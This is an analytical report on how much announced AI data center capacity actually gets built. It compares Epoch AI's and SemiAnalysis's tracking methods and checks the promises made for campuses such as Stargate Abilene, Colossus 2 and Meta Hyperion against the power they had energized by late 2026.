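# How much announced AI data center capacity gets built

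## What counts as capacity, and how Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis measure it

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of specialized chips that train and run AI models. Companies usually state its size in electrical power. The largest sites now reach a gigawatt (GW), or a thousand megawatts (MW). *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) compares a gigawatt to the power used by about a million American homes. In 2024 and 2025, companies announced campuses of at least a gigawatt much faster than builders can finish them. It is still unclear how much of that capacity will become computers that can train AI models, and how late.

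A "gigawatt" of data center capacity can mean several things. One company may count only the power that reaches its computers, while another counts the power for the whole site, including cooling, which can make the figure 40% higher. The figure may describe what a site can draw today or what its owner hopes it will draw in 2028, and sometimes the site has no permits and no customer yet.

Two organizations track large data centers individually. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, publishes a free database of them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a much larger dataset, the *Datacenter Industry Model*, to companies and investors.

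### From announcement to running chips

Announcing a data center costs very little. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes developers who publish plans based on preliminary power estimates, often with no financing, grid study or equipment on order. The three SemiAnalysis writers consider a project serious if it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a source of power, and approved permits. A signed purchase agreement or a long lease is enough for land, and power can come from the grid or from generators on the site. Even then, more than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data center, so a newcomer who announces in 2025 that a site will run in 2026 is probably wrong.

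Construction is the first stage that outsiders can watch from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the steps as site clearing, foundations, steel framing, roofing and cladding, cooling equipment and substations, and finally commissioning, when everything is tested before use. Even at this stage, companies can announce work before it is finished. Khazna, which is building a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from April 3 showed large parts of the foundations still missing, and the visible steel only neared completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by its statement. The opening date also moved, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for an "initial project phase".

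The dates that companies and officials give for a data center may refer to the end of construction or to the start of operation, which comes later. One example is Stargate Shackelford, a ten-building campus in Texas that is part of Stargate, the $500 billion program of OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The developer, Vantage, gave late 2026 as the delivery date for the first building. "Delivery" here means handing the building to the tenant, according to a note in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). A Texas state filing puts the end of construction at February 15, 2027. In *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, Epoch AI adds six months to that date for installation and commissioning, and so expects full operation on August 15, 2027. That is more than seven months after Vantage's date. Installation and commissioning account for six of those months, and the remaining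 six weeks or more would be a delay in construction.

To compare building speeds, Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, and allows more time if the cooling or power equipment is not yet in place. It also warns that some companies call a data center "operational" when it first draws power, and others when a cluster of chips comes online.

Energized capacity, the power that a finished part of a site can draw today, is different from installed chips, which satellites can't see through a roof. Even a site full of chips uses less power than its capacity. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of the maximum because of idle time and maintenance.

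### The units

IT power is the electrical capacity for computing hardware alone (servers, network equipment and storage). Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in power supplies. Dividing total facility power by IT power gives the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (very large cloud and internet companies that build their own data centers, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. Ordinary PUE is an average over a period and tends to be lower than peak PUE, because a site needs more cooling on hot summer days. Google's ordinary PUE averaged 1.09 in 2025.

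Vantage's 1.4 GW figure for its Shackelford campus refers to IT power, while the 1.2 GW headline figure for the nearby Stargate site at Abilene refers to total facility power. Epoch AI converts the Shackelford figure to about 2 GW of total facility power, because Texas summers are hot and the campus uses closed-loop cooling, which evaporates no water but needs more electricity. By total facility power, Shackelford is about two thirds larger than Abilene, although the published figures make it look only one sixth larger.

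When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it tracked total facility power. Its headline figure is now IT power, so a site's newer figure can be almost a quarter lower than its older one even if the site hasn't changed. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covered in late November 2026 had a combined capacity of 15.7 GW in IT power and 20.4 GW in total facility power. With peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, comparing a site's promised facility power with its completed IT power shows an apparent shortfall of 17% to 29%, even if the owner built the site exactly as planned.

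Power says little about computing speed, because newer chips do more work per watt. For that, Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which takes Nvidia's H100 chip as its yardstick:

H100e = peak 8-bit operations per second of all the chips at a site ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the peak 8-bit speed of one H100. Data sheets often list double that speed, but the higher figure applies only to "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros. Epoch AI halves it because, as far as it knows, most large training runs do not use sparsity. H100e lets analysts add up different chips, but it is a theoretical maximum, so a site with a million H100e will not deliver a million times the useful work of one H100.

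### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases. It also finds some sites by accident. Researchers looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, for example, came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site in the same business park. In another case, they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

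In satellite images, an AI data center differs from a warehouse in having cooling equipment outside the walls or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images that are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers an area 30 centimeters or less across.

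Permits provide some information that the images don't. Backup generators burn diesel, so a developer normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Their combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power, though at the largest AI sites it is increasingly much lower. Permit documents may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, which images can't show before the land is cleared. However, plans can change after filing, and some local governments don't post permit documents online.

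The estimate of power usually rests on the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, and racks of AI chips are too dense for ordinary air conditioning. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 generation uses over 100 kilowatts, against about 10 in a conventional data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Liquid carries the heat out of the building to one of two kinds of machine. Cooling towers evaporate water and have a few very large fans. Air-cooled chillers blow air over refrigerant coils and have many small ones. Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that the type of unit and the number and size of its fans give an estimate of how much heat it can remove. Two formulas follow:

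IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that lights and power supplies also give off. Cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and total facility power, and the overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for all seven, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute equal one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat. The permitted capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

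The match is impressive, but it tests only the step from fans to cooling. With the default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, the first formula would convert 210.5 MW of cooling into between 175 and 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW per building, less than half that. Spare cooling units might account for part of the difference, and Epoch AI also had a draft air permit with details of the towers. Converting cooling to IT power therefore takes judgment about the individual site.

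Based on product specifications alone, Epoch AI says that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its model's estimate. Where the researchers had another value to compare with, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. However, they had tuned the model on those reference data, so errors at new sites are probably larger. Overall, about 80% of IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 1,000 MW therefore probably has between 710 and 1,400 MW, though about one in five estimates should be off by more than that.

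The worst mistakes come from misreading the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for one building, which they recognized as impossible for its size. The cooling model does not cover standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI therefore collects independent evidence where it can. For Stargate Abilene, six sources, including the substations and gas turbines, gave estimates between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

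When a company discloses how many chips a site holds, Epoch AI can calculate the site's IT power by multiplying that number by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. Epoch AI trusts this method more but can seldom use it. Usually, it infers the chip type from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier, then estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power per chip. Epoch AI's field definitions mark every chip count as either a company disclosure or an estimate. The distinction matters for the last stage of the pipeline because a count derived from power capacity assumes that the building is full, so it cannot be used to detect an energized hall with half its racks empty.

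### What the database leaves out

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. It took the world total from its separate estimate of chip sales. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database started in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's capacity, and by September 2026 it had 86 sites and 44%. Much of the missing capacity is probably in sites below 100 MW, which are harder to find.

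The rule for including planned sites matters more for estimating how much announced capacity gets built. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a planned site should reach roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Construction must have started, and Epoch AI must see a significant chance that the owner will finish it. These rules are sensible for a database of real sites, but they exclude projects abandoned before construction, which a conversion rate for announcements must count. Dividing running capacity by listed capacity would therefore overstate the share of announced capacity that gets built, by an amount that can't be determined from the database.

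The rule applies to campuses, not single buildings, so some of the listed capacity has no building yet. Epoch AI lists Google's Omaha site at 237 MW today and 395 MW in 2028. The additional 158 MW is planned for two buildings whose plots were cleared but empty in May 2026. The January 2028 date for the first building assumes that foundation work started at the end of May 2026 and that Google will need 20 months, as it did for the previous building. The database can therefore be used to measure delays, and the share of planned power now available, only for campuses where earthmoving has begun.

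### SemiAnalysis's model

SemiAnalysis covers more facilities than Epoch AI and starts tracking them earlier. It follows more than 5,000 facilities and over 200 companies, with data from 2017 and forecasts to 2032, and measures capacity in what it calls critical IT power. It tracks each facility through five stages, using different evidence for each. It starts with property records and permits, which often appear before any announcement. Satellite images then show when construction begins and, later, the size of the generator yards and cooling plants, from which the firm infers the design capacity. Utility filings and public-records requests indicate when the power arrives. For the final stage, when chips are in operation, SemiAnalysis compares the site with its estimates of chip shipments.

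The firm automates much of the reading. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe software agents that monitor thousands of municipal, county, state and utility websites, some of which still publish scanned or handwritten documents. A "Vision Model", which the firm trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, identifies sites under construction. Staff also order new satellite images of specific sites on specific days, visit some sites, and watch the social media pages of local opposition groups.

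SemiAnalysis dates projects using its own estimate of how long each type of data center takes to build, rather than the developer's schedule. In September 2025, for example, an executive at DataOne, which is building a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius, promised imminent delivery of a 50 MW building. Knuhtsen and colleagues saw on a satellite image from mid-December that builders were still installing the chillers for the second 25 MW, and they expected completion in January or February 2026. SemiAnalysis uses the same kind of evidence as Epoch AI, but it also applies such timelines to projects that have barely begun. It moves early-stage projects to 2028 or later and leaves improbable ones out of its forecast, so its totals, too, depend on a judgment about which announcements to believe.

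The two trackers also do not always define a site the same way. Epoch AI groups buildings that are less than about 10 km apart and share an owner or operator, and it counts only hardware specialized for AI. SemiAnalysis combines Google's campuses around Columbus, Ohio into a cluster of more than 1 GW, of which about 500 MW serves AI, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Rankings of the "largest data center" can therefore differ even when the trackers agree about every building.

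Outsiders cannot check most of SemiAnalysis's work. SemiAnalysis sells its model, an Excel workbook with a dashboard, separately from its newsletter to hyperscalers, chip and equipment makers, and investors. Knuhtsen and colleagues write of its methods that "the full stack is not disclosed publicly". Epoch AI also sells custom research, but it links a spreadsheet of calculations to every site in its database, so readers can redo the arithmetic.

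The model could be accurate even though it is secret. Clients who risk large sums on a forecast have good reason to drop a firm that keeps missing, and SemiAnalysis has kept some very demanding clients, if its own account is right. But it also profits when readers distrust the free alternatives, and it chooses which of its successes to publish. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite as a success the forecast that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. They wrote in June, before the outcome was known, so the forecast had matched only CoreWeave's own guidance. Their public claims deserve the most weight where they rest on a dated image or a named filing that someone else could look up. The paid model also includes a quarterly score of promised against delivered megawatts for each large operator. This is about the closest either tracker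 comes to a conversion rate, but only clients can see it.

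## What the largest campuses promised and what they had built by late 2026

Readers without access to SemiAnalysis's quarterly score have to compare promises with megawatts campus by campus, which is hard because some owners announced spending rather than power. Microsoft announced its Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in dollars. Construction Digital's *Microsoft’s AI Megasite* lists $3.3 billion of spending under way, a further $4 billion, and a start by early 2026. Microsoft declined to specify how much electricity the sister site in Fayetteville, near Atlanta, would use, according to The Wall Street Journal (2025). In late 2024, Meta described Hyperion, its Louisiana campus, as a project of more than $10 billion. The budget then rose to $27 billion and, in July 2026, to over $50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to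 $50B+* (2026), and Meta now promises more than 5 GW. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* lists 1 GW by 2026 for Prometheus, Meta's Ohio campus.

Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a clearer target of 2.2 GW in 30 buildings, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). The article calls the campus "fully operational" as of October 2025, but Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) reports seven buildings running at that time, with 398 MW of IT power, about a fifth of what Epoch AI expects at completion.

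The last two columns below are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power. The announced sizes mix IT power and total facility power because the companies' announcements use both.

| Campus | Announced size, budget or date | Energized IT power, end of November 2026 | Projected full IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1 GW, claimed in January 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW, early 2027 |
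| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 2.2 GW | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW, early 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 824 MW | 824 MW, November 2026 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 1 GW by 2026 | 676 MW | 1,022 MW, July 2028 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | No site figure | 636 MW | 636 MW, June 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | $3.3 billion, start in early 2026 | 369 MW | 2,263 MW, May 2028 |
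| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | Over $10 billion in 2024; over 5 GW in July 2026 | 0 | 2,064 MW, end of 2029 |
| Stargate New Mexico | $165 billion, delivery in 2026 | 0 | 1,750 MW, end of 2028 |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | 1.4 GW, first building in late 2026 | 0 | 1,400 MW, November 2028 |
| Stargate Michigan | Over 1 GW | 0 | 988 MW, late 2028 |
| Stargate Wisconsin | Part of a 4.5 GW deal with Oracle | 0 | 902 MW, late 2028 |
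| Stargate Milam, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0 | 857 MW, end of 2028 |
| Stargate Lordstown, Ohio | Up to 1.5 GW together with Milam by 2027 | 0 | Under 300 MW of facility power, no date |

Excluding Lordstown, which has no IT estimate, these campuses had about 4.8 GW of energized IT power out of a projected 16.2 GW, or 30%. All of the energized power was at six of the campuses.

Some of that energized capacity is a forecast whose date has passed. On October 2, Epoch AI projected that Prometheus would reach 676 MW on November 30, when two gas plants were due, and Epoch AI now lists that figure. The latest 206 MW at Abilene and 127 MW at New Carlisle are also forecasts, based on typical building times. These three additions come to about 540 MW, or 11% of the energized total. The database can also lag behind events. Oracle said on September 10 that six Abilene buildings were ready, but Epoch AI's *AI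 data centers updates* (2026) records the increase only on October 28.

### How Epoch AI's 2025 forecasts turned out

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five campuses to pass 1 GW of total facility power during 2026. The table converts the IT power in Epoch AI's current records back to facility power, using a peak PUE of 1.2, or 1.4 for Colossus 2. For Abilene, it uses 147 MW per building.

| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW | Facility power at the date shown | Date in Epoch AI's record | Slip |
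|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 × 1.2 = 1,092 MW | March 23, 2026 | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 × 1.4 = 1,324 MW | June 15, 2026 | About 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 636 × 1.2 = 763 MW | June 14, 2026 (full size) | Never reaches 1 GW as planned |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 868 × 1.2 = 1,042 MW | July 14, 2027 (projected) | About 14 months |
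| Abilene | July 2026 | 8 × 147 = 1,176 MW | November 1, 2026 (estimated) | 3 to 4 months |

All five forecasts were too early, but three campuses passed 1 GW within the year, if Epoch AI is right about the last two buildings at Abilene.

The New Carlisle result is the best supported. With 910 MW of IT power, the site passes 1 GW at any peak PUE of 1.1 or more, and Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives the same month, based on its own satellite analysis. Colossus 2 went from 490 to 946 MW between two entries in its record, so it may have passed 1 GW some weeks before June 15.

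Fairwater Atlanta turned out smaller than Epoch AI had thought, though the forecast had called the site "borderline". Even with a peak PUE of 1.4, its 636 MW of IT power would be only 890 MW of facility power, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) projects no further growth. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

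Prometheus missed its target by the most. Meta put many of its chips in quick-to-build weatherproof tents, then had to wait for gas plants to power them. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) uses an infrared drone video as evidence of the campus's status on August 31. Four tents had hot roof vents, two neighboring tents had cold ones, and about 69% of the adjacent plant's turbine capacity was running. Twelve more tents to the north looked finished but had no power, and six of those must wait for a plant due in 2028. The 14-month delay depends on the PUE used to convert between computing power and total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the campus would reach 1 GW in January 2027, eight months late. On either assumption, it was still below 1 GW at the end of November.

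Epoch AI originally forecast a first phase at Fairwater Wisconsin in March 2026 and completion in September 2027. The first building opened on April 16, a few weeks late. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now puts completion in May 2028, eight months later than first forecast, but Microsoft has also redesigned the campus. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected four buildings with 3.3 GW of facility power by late 2027. The new plan has 11 buildings and 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. The expected campus is therefore smaller, although Epoch AI had warned that its first estimate was unusually speculative.

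Hyperion may have finished buildings standing idle. By September 2026, three of its nine buildings were complete and their cooling was nearly installed. But the gas turbines that the utility, Entergy Louisiana, is adding next to the campus are not due until the end of 2028, so Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) forecasts no computing there before then. A year earlier, Epoch AI had expected the first phase in January 2028. Epoch AI is still revising its forecast. On November 6, it listed 1,632 MW for 2028, and three weeks later it listed 1,117 MW for 2028 and 2,064 MW for the end of 2029. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 2,064 MW is about 2.5 GW of facility power, half of what Meta promises.

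### The dispute over Colossus 2

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, began clearing land for Colossus 2 in Memphis in February 2025. It installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to get power quickly. In January 2026 Musk claimed the site had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI looked at the cooling equipment and found enough for about 350 MW.

The difference between IT power and facility power can't explain the gap between the two figures. Cooling for 350 MW supports at most 350 MW of IT power, which at a peak PUE of 1.4 means at most 490 MW of facility power, about half of Musk's figure. Epoch AI might have missed temporary coolers, and it allows for mobile units in its 2027 forecast. But to close the gap in January, temporary coolers would have had to provide more cooling than all the equipment Epoch AI could see.

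A later securities filing by SpaceX supports the lower figure. It describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using roughly 210 MW, and a second of 110,000 newer GB300 processors using 220 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first cluster to October 2025 and the second to April 2026. If those dates are right, the site had 239 MW of IT power when Musk made the claim. Even with the second cluster running, it would have had 490 MW of IT power, or 686 MW of facility power.

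SpaceXAI did build the capacity, about five months after Musk's claim. The filing describes a further expansion of at least 220,000 GB300 processors and over 400 MW, which Epoch AI considers complete by June 15, 2026. This is consistent with two separate checks, which showed that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. By the end of November, Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW of IT power, the most of any AI data center known to Epoch AI.

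xAI's build was also very fast, although it missed the company's 12-month projection for the whole project. It took 15 to 16 months to go from land clearing to 1 GW of facility power, compared with about 25 at New Carlisle and 29 at Abilene. Musk's claim about what was running in January was badly wrong, but by the summer the project had progressed enough that dismissing it because of that claim would have been a mistake.

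### Stargate

OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, and Reuters later put it at up to $500 billion and 10 GW. By April 2026, Epoch AI counted over 9 GW of planned facility power at seven US sites. All seven showed some activity, but only Abilene was running, and the site at Lordstown, Ohio, was just cleared land.

Epoch AI first estimated Abilene's running capacity at 0.6 GW, counting four of its eight buildings. On April 22 Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which implied two buildings, and the next day Epoch AI cut its estimate to 0.3 GW. The third and fourth buildings had looked complete from above since March. Epoch AI now dates their opening to May 23, but that may be too early. Cleanview cites a press release in which the developer, Crusoe, said they were still not online in June. Crusoe had planned to finish them in March.

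On September 10, Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, to the customer. Oracle owns the chips, so Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates November 1, because Building 8 looked in March much like Building 3 did seven months before opening.

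The seven sites have a total planned capacity of about 9.6 GW of facility power. In April, 0.3 GW was running, or 3% of that total. The 1.2 GW now at Abilene is 12% of the total, or 9% counting only the six buildings Oracle has confirmed.

That share will probably rise slowly at first. In Epoch AI's records, the next Stargate building with its own opening date is the first at Shackelford, a 140 MW building expected in August 2027. Nine more of the same size should follow there by November 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* (2026) and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* (2026) both project full capacity in the last quarter of 2028. The Michigan partners held their groundbreaking ceremony only on June 1, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026).

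It is suspicious that five sites are all forecast to finish within a few months of each other, and at least two of the dates are based partly on rules of thumb. Earlier campuses took a median of two to two and a half years to go from land clearing to 1 GW, which would put Milam's completion around January 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) moves this to the end of 2028 because delays are more likely than speedups. For New Mexico, Epoch AI took a completion date of the end of 2027 from a stormwater permit and again added a year. These forecasts are therefore somewhat more cautious than the November 2025 ones.

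In March 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Stargate's Abilene campus from 1.2 to 2.1 GW. Microsoft then took up the adjacent 900 MW with Crusoe, so the capacity may still get built. The Stargate projects in the United Kingdom and Norway have halted.

Stargate's developers hoped to save time by generating their own power. At Shackelford, they plan 2.58 GW of generation for 1.4 GW of IT power, with no public plan to connect to the grid, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*. At Abilene, Crusoe built the first two buildings in 12 months, faster than any others Cleanview has measured. But over the following winter, power and cooling problems took the site offline for days at a time, and the later buildings fell behind. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which was started at around the same time and runs on grid power, reached 1 GW before Abilene. Cleanview also reports that Crusoe's data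 centers with their gas plants cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, compared with $9–11 billion for a typical building without chips.

The later delays to the second half of the Abilene campus seem to have come at least as much from fitting out the buildings as from the supply of electricity. In Epoch AI's record, the on-site power plant looked complete in March 2026 and the large substation in July, while work inside Buildings 5 to 8 was still going on.

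### Three dates for Project Jupiter

Stargate's New Mexico site, also called Project Jupiter, has no power yet. When Doña Ana County approved the four-building campus in September 2025, delivery was expected in 2026, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. In June 2026, Oracle told investors to expect delivery to the customer in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects completion at the end of 2028. Knuhtsen and colleagues do not expect the site to have power until 2029.

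The last two dates are further apart than they look, because Epoch AI expects every building to be running before SemiAnalysis expects any of them to have power. Epoch AI based its date on the stormwater permit and the buildings' visible progress, while SemiAnalysis looked mainly at where the electricity would come from.

The developers planned two gas power plants on the site and applied for a separate air permit for each. Under federal rules, a plant that can emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a "major source" and faces a stricter review. The developers asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. New Mexico's environment department found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and that limits so close to the threshold would be unenforceable. One application also left the choice of turbine models open, "depending on availability for purchase". In March 2026,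 after about 7,155 public comments, the department ordered a hearing and postponed its decision from April to July.

Oracle withdrew the turbine applications on April 27 and applied instead to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Expected nitrogen oxide emissions fell to about 37 tons a year. The fuel cells still need gas, which was supposed to arrive through a new pipeline by August 15, 2026.

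The pipeline company, Transwestern, had asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for fast-track approval. In March New Mexico's State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. In April FERC's staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. Transwestern failed to resolve the objection within the 30 days allowed, so in May FERC opened a full review and demanded an analysis of routes that avoid state land. Transwestern replied under oath that no viable alternative route exists. SemiAnalysis then moved its forecast for first power to 2029.

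Most of the news since June has been bad for Oracle's schedule. In July, the state land commissioner refused the pipeline a second time, D'Ammassa (2026) reported in *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*. *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) gives February 1, 2027 as the pipeline's new target date and mentions a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events outside a party's control prevent it from meeting a contract. The public hearing on the air permit was set for October 19, more than a year after the county's approval. In mid-October, crews were working near the cooling equipment, but nobody had started building the power system, Gentin (2026) reported in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*.

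Oracle is now considering trucking in the gas. It already does this at a data center near Salt Lake City, at about four times the price of pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies. Trucks could supply a first building without waiting for the pipeline, which makes SemiAnalysis's 2029 date less certain than it was in June. But Oracle would still need an air permit, and supplying the whole 2.45 GW campus by road would be a much larger undertaking. A working first building by June 2027 looks unlikely, since in October Oracle had neither the permit nor a power plant under construction.

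## How much of the wider pipeline is late or will never be built

Oracle, Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis give three different dates for one campus in New Mexico. Estimates for the whole industry differ even more, mainly because they cover different things.

The best-known estimate comes from Sightline Climate, a data firm, which warned that up to half of the data center projects due in 2026 could be late (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). The Financial Times published an estimate for American projects by SynMax, which tracks construction on satellite images. Tom's Hardware summarizes it in *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). Two analysts at GlobalData, which keeps a database of construction projects, reported in MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) that few of the previous year's announcements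 had led to building work. Synergy Research Group counted the American pipeline for Haranas's *US Data Center Capacity Will ‘Double’ Despite ‘Local’ Concerns* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis replied to the more pessimistic estimates in June 2026.

| Firm | What it counts | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | Capacity due in 2026, worldwide | 5 GW under construction, up to 11 GW with no sign of work |
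| SynMax | US projects due in 2026 | About 40% likely to be more than three months late |
| GlobalData | Projects announced in 2025, worldwide | 526 of 583 not yet under construction by June 2026 |
| Synergy | US sites in the pipeline, July 2026 | Over 700 sites with 45 GW, due over the next few years |
| SemiAnalysis | Its own forecast for the end of 2026, North America | Changed by about 1% in six months for hyperscalers' own sites, and by under 5% for colocation (rented space) |

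SemiAnalysis, SynMax and GlobalData sell the data behind their estimates, and Sightline is also a commercial data firm, so outsiders can check few of these numbers site by site.

### What Sightline and GlobalData counted

Sources give two different versions of Sightline's total for 2026. The Axios figures, 5 GW under construction and another 11 GW, add up to 16 GW worldwide. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who trace the dispute to a Bloomberg article of April 1, cite roughly 12 GW for the United States, also with about 5 GW under construction. Either almost all the capacity Sightline saw under construction was in the United States, or someone attached the worldwide 5 GW to the US total.

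No work was visible for 69% of the world total and 58% of the American total. Sightline's figure of "up to half" is lower than both, presumably because some of that capacity could still have opened in time. But data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so builders would have had to work much faster than usual.

In July, the energy intelligence firm Currence estimated that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 would be late (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be*). Its figures of 16, 5 and 11 GW match Sightline's, so the two estimates probably share data, and Currence's should not count as independent confirmation.

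Sightline's database had only nine canceled projects. Some news outlets wrote that half of the data centers had been canceled, but Sightline never found that. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, but a record of nearly 6 GW still opened that year.

A large AI data center takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build, so most projects announced in 2025 had little chance of being far along by June 2026. This makes GlobalData's figure less alarming than it sounds. Older projects are more informative, and 387 announced in 2024 and 149 announced in 2023 had not started either. But the article gives no totals for those years, and 387 is also its number of "medium likelihood" projects from 2025, so one of the two may be a copying error.

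GlobalData rated 31 of the 526 unstarted projects as highly likely to go ahead, 387 as medium and 108 as low. If the other 57 projects announced in 2025 all get built, the completed share of the 583 would be 15% with only the highly likely projects added and 81% with the medium ones added too. That range is too wide to be of much use, and it is based on the number of projects rather than megawatts, so a 50 MW building counts as much as a 5 GW campus.

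### SemiAnalysis's rebuttal

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline misses most of the construction under way. By their count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction on their own sites. The two figures may not be comparable, since Sightline's 5 GW covers only capacity due in 2026, and Knuhtsen and colleagues do not say whether theirs does.

According to Epoch AI's records, three campuses (Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene and Fairwater Wisconsin) added about 2 GW of IT power, or 2.7 GW of total facility power, from April to November 2026, assuming the records are right about the last two Abilene buildings. All of that capacity was still unfinished at the beginning of April, so if Sightline's figure were right, these three sites would account for 40–55% of the capacity under construction worldwide for 2026. That is hard to believe, so SemiAnalysis is probably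 right that Sightline's figure is much too low.

SemiAnalysis also objects that most of the capacity Sightline flagged was never going to open in 2026. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026. Its website has little beyond a contact button, and satellite images show no work. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus but promised only 50 MW for 2026. Some public estimates list all 1.2 GW as due that year, which overstates the late capacity by a factor of 24.

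SemiAnalysis is right to leave such projects out of a 2026 forecast, but if Data City is never built, it has to count as a failure in any estimate of the share of announced capacity that gets completed.

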